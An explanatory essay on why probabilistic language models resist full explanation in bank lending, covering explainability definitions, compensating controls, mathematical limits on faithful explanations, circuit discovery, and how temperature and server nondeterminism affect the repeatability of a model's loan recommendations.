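# The Limits of Explaining Probabilistic AI Models, and the Compensating Controls Used When Full Explanation Is Out of Reach

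## What a full explanation would be, and what a compensating control is

The explainability of an artificial intelligence model is the extent to which a person can account for its output. Anyone can follow a short list of rules from start to finish. But a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by running a request through billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet turn that calculation into a full set of reasons for someone else to check. Many regulations, especially in banking, are based on the assumption that someone can supply such reasons. When nobody can, regulators sometimes accept other safeguards, such as extra testing, limits on use, or human review before a decision takes effect. Auditors call this kind of safeguard a compensating control.

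### One application, two decisions

Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan. The bank first uses a scorecard, a table that assigns points for facts about the applicant, and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. The numbers below are invented.

| Fact | This applicant | Points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 41% | 10 | 40 |
| Accounts in arrears | two | 5 | 50 |
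| Share of credit card limit in use | 85% | 10 | 30 |
| Time in current job | four years | 25 | 30 |

The applicant scores 50, below the cut-off of 85, so the bank refuses the loan. A loan officer with the table can explain the whole decision and answer follow-up questions. With no arrears, the applicant would have scored 95 and received the loan. Lower debt payments alone would have raised the score to at most 80, which is still below the cut-off.

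Now the bank gives a language model the same file, which contains the form, the bank statements, and a letter from the applicant explaining the arrears, and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The model outputs "decline", followed by a fluent paragraph about arrears and heavy debt. The verdict matches the scorecard's, and the reasons appear to match too. But the paragraph is more output from the same model, not a record of the calculation behind the verdict.

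(The second decision is hypothetical. In Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), lawyers at the firm describe the usual route for a mortgage: a conventional algorithm scores the application and a human underwriter probably reviews it.)

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes explainability from interpretability. It defines explainability as the extent to which a person can account for a model's output, such as why it refused a loan. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, including how it arrived at the refusal. An interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not hold, since a person can sometimes describe how a model behaves without understanding what happens inside it. Both are matters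 of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the words the other way round. In it, explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". NIST is revising the framework, so this may change. For now, a bank told only that its model must be "explainable" could reasonably produce either a list of reasons or a description of how the model works. The Financial Stability Institute's usage is more useful for lending, because applicants want to know why the bank made its decision.

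How much has to be explained also varies. Local explainability covers one output, while global explainability covers the model's overall behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly care about the local kind, while developers, validators and regulators need the global kind. The scorecard's table provides both. With the language model, an analyst might find out which facts contributed to this refusal and still not know what the model would do with the next file.

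The Debevoise lawyers think no one needs a complete explanation. They distinguish the main reasons for a decision from a full statement of every factor and its weight, and they argue that people cannot give the full statement either. A loan officer who turns someone down may not know how much a gloomy view of the economy influenced the decision. This is a fair point, but loan officers have different blind spots, whereas a bank may use one model for every application, so any quirk in it affects every applicant.

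Even a short list of main reasons has to be accurate. An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model actually did, and merely plausible when it sounds right. The scorecard's explanation is automatically faithful because the points are the calculation. But suppose clumsy spelling in the applicant's letter tipped the language model toward refusal. The paragraph about arrears and debt would still be plausible, because both facts would be true of the applicant and an experienced lender would accept them as reasons. To catch the problem, someone would have to remove the letter, rerun the file several times, and find that the model now recommends approval with the arrears and debt unchanged.

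Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this among the known failings of explanation techniques, along with a second that makes it worse, the lack of any accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They apply the same caution to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Debevoise's lawyers go further and hold that a language model's account of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". It is safer to claim only that such an account may be right or wrong, and that nobody can tell which by reading it.

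### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then transform these lists, combining each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it. The arithmetic uses billions of parameters, numbers that the training process adjusted again and again until the model predicted text well. At the end the model has a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

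$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the next word is the recommendation, and "decline" scores 2, "approve" scores 1 and everything else scores far lower, the probabilities are about 73% for "decline" and 27% for "approve". The program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw lower-scoring tokens. With these scores, the program would recommend approving the same applicant, on the same file, about one time in four.

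The random draw explains why the answer changes from one run to the next, but not why "decline" scored 2. Everything before the draw is ordinary arithmetic, and an engineer who had the parameters could print out every multiplication. The printout would be useless to the applicant, because hardly any line in it would stand for something a lender would recognise, such as income or a missed payment. Debevoise's lawyers confuse this difficulty with randomness when they write that the outputs are probabilistic and "therefore defy step by step tracing".

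This is opacity due to complexity, and it would remain if the model's maker published everything. Opacity due to secrecy has different remedies. If a vendor sold the bank the scorecard above but withheld the points table, the bank could not see how a simple model worked, and a contract clause requiring disclosure would fix that. Language models usually have both problems, since few banks have the money or computing power to build their own, and developers may not want to reveal how their models work or what went into their training. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Disclosure rules can reduce that share but will do much less about complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that a model's future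 behaviour remains hard to assess even where its developer has released its parameters.

### Compensating controls

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses in place of a requirement it cannot meet, to reduce the same risk in another way. Auditors have used the term since at least 1977, when the US General Accounting Office told them to evaluate "offsetting or compensating controls" wherever they found weak ones, in *Automated Systems*, a draft guide to auditing computer systems. For example, one of the guide's questionnaires covered whether different people designed, programmed and tested a system. If not, the auditor had to note what the agency did instead. If it did nothing, the auditor had to describe how the gap affected the reliability of the whole system.

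Later standards defined compensating controls more strictly. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a public company's financial controls, auditors must consider compensating controls when they judge how serious a weakness is. But a control mitigates the weakness only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to users of the accounts.

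PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which binds businesses that handle card data, allows a compensating control only where a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a business from meeting a requirement as written. The control must match the original requirement's intent and rigour, and offset the risk that the requirement "was designed to defend against". It must also go beyond what the standard already demands for the same item, and address any new risk created by not meeting the original requirement. A business cannot use it to make up for a requirement it missed in the past. An independent assessor checks these conditions every year.

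The most important condition is that a compensating control must offset the same risk as the original requirement. The standard gives an example of measures that fail this condition. Administrators' passwords must be encrypted when they travel over a network, so that an eavesdropper cannot read them. A business that cannot encrypt them may not use long, complex passwords and a lockout after repeated wrong guesses as compensating controls, because these protect against guessing rather than eavesdropping, and the standard already requires them. But a business waiting for a vendor to repair a software flaw may isolate the affected part of its network, restrict which devices can reach it and monitor all traffic going there, because together these measures address the attack that the repair would have blocked. The *compensating controls* entry in NIST's glossary of security terms has a similar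 but looser requirement, "equivalent or comparable protection".

The test is awkward to apply to the language model that reads loan files, because requiring an explanation guards against several risks at once. Without an explanation, the bank may misjudge credit risk or discriminate without noticing, and an applicant whose file contains someone else's arrears may never learn that the arrears mattered, and so never correct the error. Comparing approval rates between groups helps with discrimination but does nothing to help that applicant. Human oversight and monitoring should therefore be assessed by which of these risks they offset, and how precisely, rather than as general substitutes for explanation.

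Compensating controls are for organisations that a constraint prevents from meeting a requirement. PCI SSC has a separate procedure for those that would rather meet the requirement's objective in their own way. O'Connor and Bloomfield's *All About INFI*, a slide presentation for the council, rules out business convenience and poor planning as grounds. By that standard, a bank that chooses a language model when a scorecard would do the job has no such constraint. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow some such choices through a waiver for complex models that perform markedly better than simple ones, but the waiver rests on benefits rather than necessity, which strains the older meaning of "compensating control".

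### Three ways of checking a model

Banks relied on fallible models long before language models existed. They use model risk management, the practice of testing, approving, documenting and monitoring models to limit the harm from their errors. Three US banking agencies set out the current American version in April 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes three forms of checking.

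The first is a review of conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense regardless of its results. For the scorecard, a reviewer can ask whether a clean payment record deserves as many as 50 points, or why the table leaves out savings. For the language model, the reviewer can read the bank's instructions and whatever the vendor discloses, but cannot look up a weight on arrears because the model has no such entry.

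Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as how many borrowers who scored between 85 and 95 defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected once products, customers or market conditions have changed. Neither requires anyone to understand how the model works internally, so both matter more when an explanation is missing. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies partly accept this, writing that for some models, benchmarking against other models or measures of interpretability may be more practical than a review of the theory. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Both measures are compensating controls, although the agencies don't call them that.

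The other two checks are probably not enough on their own. Outcomes come late, since a five-year loan can take years to go bad. They also come only from approved applicants, so the repayment data cannot show when the bank wrongly refused someone. The same is true with a scorecard, but there a reviewer can read the table and spot an absurd entry. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, drawing on the work of Singapore's central bank, report that in many other uses of generative AI a settled right answer to compare with may be hard to find. They also point out a problem for monitoring, which is that a change to a model would normally trigger a fresh review, but nobody has made clear what counts as a change to an AI model.

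They also find it ironic that model risk rules make explanation matter most for the models that lack it. The rules call for the most intensive checking of the riskiest models, and a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating.

All of this applies to language models only by analogy. The three American agencies left generative AI out of their guidance because they considered it too new and fast-changing, and told banks to use their own risk management and governance to determine the controls. The guidance covers the scorecard if a statistician fitted its points to past loans, but not a language model used to read the same file. The guidance is not binding for the models it covers, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

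## Mathematical limits on explaining a large model

It is partly a mathematical question whether a full explanation of a language model is impossible or only beyond anyone's reach today. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) settle one strict version of this question by proving what they call a quadrilemma. Four conditions cannot all hold together: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can understand the explanation of its behaviour, and the explanation is completely faithful.

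### Complexity, log loss and faithfulness

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million copies of "01" make a string two million characters long, but its complexity is tiny because one line of code can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of two million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

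Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, written $C(y \mid x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. For a chatbot, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. An environment is complex if the right answers have high complexity on average, even given the prompts.

The measure of performance is log perplexity, also called log loss. If the model gives the right answer $y$ a probability of $Q(y \mid x)$, the log loss is $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The language model in the loan example gave "decline" a probability of 73% and "approve" 27%. Its log loss is about 0.45 bits if "decline" was right and 1.9 bits if "approve" was. The log loss of a long answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a low total means the model gave the right text a fairly high probability throughout.

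Here, an explanation is completely faithful if a program fixed in advance can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. A unique label such as "Model 7" does not qualify, because it identifies the model without providing the information needed to compute those probabilities.

Nobody has a good mathematical definition of what a person can understand, so Suzuki and Wang require only that an explanation be short enough to read, which is necessary for understanding it and easier to define. They estimate that a person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format. A company that publishes the code and parameters of such a model has published a completely faithful explanation, but reading it once would take four years at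 that rate. Some long explanations are easy to understand because they are repetitive, such as a million copies of "01", but a short program can generate them, and that program is itself a short explanation.

### Why a faithful explanation has to be long

Take an explanation $e$ of the model's behaviour on the prompt $x$. If it has $|e|$ characters and each takes up at most $L$ bits, then for every possible answer $y$

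$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L|e| + 2\log_2(L|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

The left side of the inequality is the log loss plus the length of the explanation and a small extra term. The right side is the complexity of the answer, shifted by a constant $c$ that is the same for every model, prompt and answer. The inequality also holds on average over the prompts and answers in an environment.

The proof uses a method for sending the answer to a computer that already has the prompt. The sender first transmits the explanation. Because the explanation is completely faithful, the computer can use it to calculate the probability the model gives to every answer. The sender then indicates the answer with a standard code. The code divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each answer, with lengths equal to the probabilities, and identifies an answer by a binary fraction inside its segment.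 Likely answers have long segments, so they need only a few digits. The number of digits needed is at most the log loss plus four.

The explanation, this code and a fixed decoder together form a program that outputs $y$. The complexity of $y$ is the length of the shortest such program, so it is at most the length of this one. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

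Suppose, with invented numbers, a model writes a long report with a complexity of 100,000 bits, and its log loss on the report is 30,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to supply the other 70,000 bits or so, which is about 10,000 characters at 7 bits each. For a worse model, with a log loss of 60,000 bits on the same report, the explanation would need only about 5,700 characters. Ten thousand characters fit on a few pages, but each would have to carry new information, so the pages would look more like dense code than prose.

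Randomness alone doesn't make the explanation longer. A record of 100,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of around 100,000 bits. Even a perfect model of the coin has a log loss of 100,000 bits, but "heads and tails are equally likely" explains that model completely. Suzuki and Wang show more generally in an appendix that the unpredictability of the outputs alone implies nothing about the length of an explanation. The explanation becomes long when a good model has captured structure that no short program can reproduce.

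### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover explanations that are only nearly faithful, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. This is a large exception, because most people who ask for an explanation would be content with the main reasons. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

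*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) covers approximate explanations. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same complexity. But the input on which they differ might never come up at any bank. Rao also shows that, for functions whose output changes only gradually with the input, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. This bound applies to the class of functions as a whole, so a particular lending model may be much easier to approximate. Local explanations can be much simpler, because they need to be accurate only for inputs close to the case being explained.

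Rao concludes from this that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. This conclusion depends heavily on requiring the error to be negligible. A regulator can still accept a stated error rate, or ask only about the case at hand, without demanding something mathematically impossible.

We also can't put actual numbers into the inequality, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a text gives an upper limit on its complexity, but the theorem needs a lower one. So nobody can say how long a complete explanation of a particular language model must be. Suzuki and Wang accept that if someone found a short program that wrote as well as a language model, the environment would be simple and the quadrilemma would disappear. They think such a program is unlikely to exist, because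 no program wrote well until large models arrived, but they call this a hypothesis. Although the theorem is proved, its application to ordinary language depends on that hypothesis.

Another difficulty is the constant $c$, whose possible size Suzuki and Wang do not discuss. In their proof it is negative, and its magnitude is at least three times the length of the program that reads the explanations. That program may be small if the explanations are in a compact formal language. If they are in ordinary English, the program would have to understand English, and the programs that do this well are language models, which take up billions of bits. Subtracting a number that large from 100,000 leaves no limit. Human readers also bring a great deal of knowledge to what they read, so a short explanation can convey a lot to them. The constant stays fixed as outputs get longer, so the theorem does eventually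 set a limit, but possibly only for enormous amounts of output.

The inequality implies almost nothing for a single loan decision. This is an inference from the formula, not a claim in the paper. A program that prints "decline" needs only a few dozen bits, whatever the reasons for the refusal, so the explanation can be that short too. Suzuki and Wang define faithfulness by what the model outputs and how often, so "decline 73%, approve 27%", with the percentages given exactly, is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that file. It is useless to the applicant because it does not give the reasons for the refusal.

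By the same inference, the theorem matters more when someone treats many decisions as one long output. A million yes-or-no recommendations can have a complexity of up to about a million bits. If their complexity were 800,000 bits and the model's log loss on them were 300,000 bits, the explanation would need about 500,000 bits, or about 71,000 characters, again ignoring the constant. A scorecard could make the same number of decisions with a far shorter explanation, because its points table and cut-off determine every one. The limit therefore applies much more to a validator who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general than to one applicant who wants a reason.

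The theorem may also apply to the model's inner workings, even for one decision. Suzuki and Wang point out that an analyst can add the model's internal numbers to its output and apply the theorem to the combination. Those numbers are fixed once the file is fixed, so the log loss on them is zero, and the explanation has to account for all of their complexity. A short explanation therefore cannot be complete unless a short program can produce them. In the terms used for lending, the theorem limits interpretability more than explainability.

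### The expert-system argument

A looser argument reaches a more sweeping conclusion. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares language models with expert systems, programs built mainly in the 1980s from "if this, then that" rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
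2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the language model can do, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that nobody can capture in rules.

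The argument fails at its fourth step. History shows only that the expert systems people wrote were weaker than language models, not that every possible set of rules is. A language model's code and parameters are themselves a set of exact instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the model's behaviour on every input. Cheng can correctly reply that nobody could read them, but the argument then needs a proof that no shorter set would do, and forty years of failed attempts don't prove that. Suzuki and Wang's inequality makes the point better because it concerns the length of the rules rather than their existence.

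Cheng also argues that a model's structure makes it impossible to express in discrete rules. On this view, human language and logic use separate symbols, whereas a model's parameters all affect one another continuously, so an explanation always leaves something out. But a language model already runs on discrete rules, because it runs on a digital computer that stores every parameter as a finite string of bits.

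Cheng also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself. But the theorem concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

Even if the contradiction held, it would show only that some part is left unexplained. That part could include a model's oddest mistakes as well as its best work, so it need not be the same as the valuable part. Cheng's practical advice, to restrict what a model can do through permissions and other outside limits, is sounder than the proof. Such limits work whatever is going on inside the model, so the advice holds even if a complete explanation is possible.

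### The cost of finding an explanation

A short and accurate explanation may exist and still take too long to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models that take a list of yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. They asked how quickly the computing time grows with the size of the model for several kinds of question, including three that an applicant or a validator might raise:

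| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that must change to reverse the outcome? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the outcome, whatever the others are? | Quick | Hard | Harder still |
| With some facts fixed, how many of the possible cases would get a yes? | Hard | Quick | Hard |

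"Quick" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no quick method works in every case, if certain standard conjectures are true, the best known being that P does not equal NP. A decision diagram is a generalised decision tree. A linear model adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a cut-off, much as the scorecard does.

The first question is quick to answer for a linear model such as the scorecard. Anyone looking for the smallest change can list the possible gains and start with the largest. The applicant was 35 points short, and clearing the arrears adds 45, so that change alone is enough. This method can miss the answer in a neural network, because changing one fact can alter the effect of another. Trying every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts would mean running the network about a quadrillion times.

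These results describe worst cases. A particular network may be easy to analyse, and an analyst who doesn't need the smallest change can often find a small one by trial and error. Barceló and colleagues studied networks much simpler than a language model, but a language model contains similar layers, so exact answers are unlikely to be any easier to get for a language model.

Simple models don't do better on every line of the table, either. Counting the possible cases is as hard for a linear model as for a neural network, and finding the smallest decisive set of facts is hard even for a decision diagram. Barceló and colleagues present computing time only as a definition of interpretability that mostly agrees with common opinion about which models are easier to interpret, not as the right one.

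Researchers who look inside a network often search for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. In the usual procedure, as described in *Certified Circuits* (2026), they define the behaviour by a set of examples, represent the model as a graph of connected components, and extract a small part of the graph that is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how much computation such searches require and finds that many are intractable even for fairly simple networks. Some remain intractable even when an approximate answer would do, although certain more modest questions are manageable. In practice, researchers rely on shortcuts that can find useful circuits but don't guarantee finding the smallest one.

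### Several explanations for one network

A successful search may still not settle how the network works. Suppose a small network flags a loan file when exactly one of two documents is missing. One analyst finds a part of the network that seems to check whether at least one document is missing, then rules out the case where both are. Another finds a different part that seems to check separately whether only the first or only the second is missing, then combines the results. Both descriptions give the right answer for all four combinations of present and missing documents. If the network has enough redundancy, both parts may also reproduce its output, even though the analysts disagree about its intermediate steps.

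Researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. It is called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

Small changes in the examples can also change the explanation. *Certified Circuits* cites work from 2025 in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that one method found in language models, although the behaviour under study was the same. It also cites earlier findings that an explanation can look faithful on the examples used to find it but fail on others.

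Circuits are still useful despite both problems, since two circuits may share the component that matters, and an analyst can test a circuit on fresh examples or switch parts of it off. But because of them, a bank that presents a single circuit as the explanation of its model has shown less than it seems to. A validator would want to know whether a second analyst, working from reworded files, would find the same circuit. There are also impossibility results for feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output.

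### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. In a 2019 essay she wrote that for tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful entries such as income or missed payments, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones if the data is carefully prepared. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. On this view, a bank that struggles to explain an opaque model used for ordinary lending decisions could have avoided the problem by using a simpler model.

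This is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem because Rudin in effect denies its first condition. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that in a simple enough environment, a model can perform perfectly and have a short, completely faithful explanation. If a points table captures nearly everything in the data that helps to predict default, then the part of the environment that matters is simple, the rest may be random, and the quadrilemma doesn't arise.

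How often this is true has to be tested, and one good result with a simple model doesn't show that a simple model will do well on the next dataset. The comparison also depends on who prepared the columns and how much effort they put in, because that work can remove much of the difficulty. A very small gain in accuracy may be worth a lot to a bank with millions of borrowers, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assume that some complex models perform markedly better, since they propose a waiver for those that do.

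The case for simple models is weakest where the input is free text. A scorecard can't process an applicant's letter about missed payments until someone turns it into columns, perhaps "illness: yes" and "back at work: yes", and whoever does so decides what to leave out. A bank could have a language model fill in those columns and a scorecard make the decision. A refusal would then have a short and faithful explanation in terms of the columns. Nobody could fully explain how the language model filled them in, but a loan officer could check them against the letter.

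## Random sampling and the repeatability of answers

The random draw explains why a language model's recommendation can change between runs on the same file, but it doesn't explain the scores behind the recommendation. A bank that wants steadier answers can lower the temperature, if the model's vendor allows it.

### Temperature and the draw

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every score before the program turns the scores into probabilities:

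$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the bank allows the model a third recommendation, "refer", which sends the file to a person. The scores are 2 for "decline", 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refer". At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "decline" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score, which widens the gaps between them.

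| Temperature | "Decline" | "Approve" | "Refer" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 23% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs simply take the token with the highest score.

Halving the temperature cuts the disagreement between repeated answers by more than half, but it doesn't explain any of the scores. A low temperature also hides how close a decision was. At a temperature of zero, an applicant with scores of 2 for "decline" and 1.99 for "approve" is refused every time, as is an applicant with scores of 2 and 1.

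Random sampling can make a refusal harder to explain. If the model would have approved the applicant on a different random draw, the refusal was partly due to chance, and nothing in the applicant's file can explain that part.

Banks often can't turn the randomness off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from requests to those models. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often models make things up, reports that users cannot set temperature for the GPT family either, and that Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for Gemini 3.

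### Fixing the seed

A computer makes random draws with a formula that produces a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value, called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. In the example at temperature 1, the program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and print "decline" if it is below 0.67, "approve" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "refer" if it is higher. If the seed produces 0.80, the program prints "approve", and it will do so again for anyone who reruns the file with that seed and gets the same scores. Another seed might produce 0.30, in which case the program would print "decline", and that answer could be reproduced in the same way. An auditor can therefore reproduce either answer exactly without knowing why "decline" scored 2.

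Reproducibility is still useful for investigating a decision. If an analyst removes the applicant's letter and the recommendation changes, they can't tell from one pair of runs whether the missing letter or the random draw caused the change. Fixing the draw makes the letter the only difference between the runs.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally define a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator always produce scores that are identical to the last bit. They note that the definition does not require the outputs to be correct.

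### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but on most servers the same file still doesn't produce the same text every time, because the model's token scores can change slightly between runs. For the same reason, fixing the seed does not guarantee the same text (*CoRun*, 2026).

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

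Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the varying order of additions to changes in batch size, rather than to the chip's many processors finishing at unpredictable times, as engineers often assume. A server handles requests in batches, and its software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip busy. Sending exactly the same batch again gives identical results. But a bank doesn't control who else is using the server, so an applicant's scores depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

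These differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens nearly tie. But once one token changes, the model computes everything after it from a different text. The company's researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but a split between "approve" and "decline" would change the decision.

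The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with a first version of it and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Later work has reduced how much determinism slows a server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a deterministic answer could roughly halve the output of a whole batch, and proposed enforcing determinism only for the requests that need it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the deterministic modes of two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, and its own method at 1.04 to 1.17 times. It also found that, in SGLang's standard mode, changing only the load on the server changed the answers,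 not just the wording, for 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

Existing deterministic modes don't always give repeatable answers. Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang on two models. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches when the researchers varied the batch, or the way the server divided up or reused its work. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes. Exact repeatability, unlike complete explanation, is therefore an engineering problem that can be solved by accepting slower speed. A bank that rents a model through a vendor's server still depends on the vendor to accept that slowdown.

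### Hallucinations and unlikely draws

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that in extreme cases "an unlikely draw" can lead a model to hallucinate, or state something false with confidence. For example, if a false answer has a probability of 9%, the model will give it about once in eleven runs. A lower temperature will make it rarer.

But the false answer may have the highest score. If it had the score that "decline" has in the table, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise its probability from 67% to 87%. At a temperature of zero, the program would print it every time.

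Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often this sort of error still occurs at temperature zero. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts, then asked 35 open models questions about them, including trap questions about things not in the documents. At temperature zero, seven models compared on different hardware invented answers to between about 1.6% and 29% of the trap questions.

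Roig also reports that a higher temperature produced the least fabrication in 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and concludes that setting temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. This conclusion overinterprets the count. Three of the four temperatures tested were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time, but one did so only 53% of the time. The figures fit better with temperature zero reducing fabrication slightly on average, with plenty still remaining. *HalluHard* found the effect of temperature negligible.

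*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled answers that models had confidently gotten wrong, ten times each. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82% to 86% of the new answers contained the same false name. At 0.7 the share was still around 70%, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of the samples. Because the study selected confident errors, these figures don't show what share of all hallucinations recur this way. But unlikely draws can't explain errors that keep recurring. These errors come from what the model learned in training, which can reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Any system that uses agreement between samples as a confidence score would also wrongly score them as reliable.

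### Repeatability testing

A bank can test a model by checking how often its decision changes, called the flip rate, when the same case is run several times, reworded, or altered in details that should not matter, such as the applicant's name. The bank should also change details that do matter, because a model that declined everyone would have a flip rate of zero. These tests don't require access to the model's inner workings, so a bank can run them on a vendor's model.

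A few repeated runs give little information about any one case. If a model approves an application 90% of the time, four runs will all return "approve" about 66% of the time. Otherwise, they will nearly always return a mixture of answers. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) identified 65 possible close calls, which were requests that a model had approved in one, two or three of four runs. In another 34 runs of each request, only 24 of the 65 still had approval rates between 25% and 75%.

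Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how wording affects decisions about money, using complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and other lenders. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. On 1,000 complaints set aside for the final test, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about payment for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. In 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini gave at least one of the 36 versions a different decision from the rest.

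Those rates look low partly because payments were rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded a payment in 8.6% of cases. If payments were awarded at random at that rate, two versions of a complaint would get different results only about 16% of the time, so 3.8% is roughly a quarter of the rate expected by chance. A validator should compare a flip rate with that chance rate, not with 50% or 100%.

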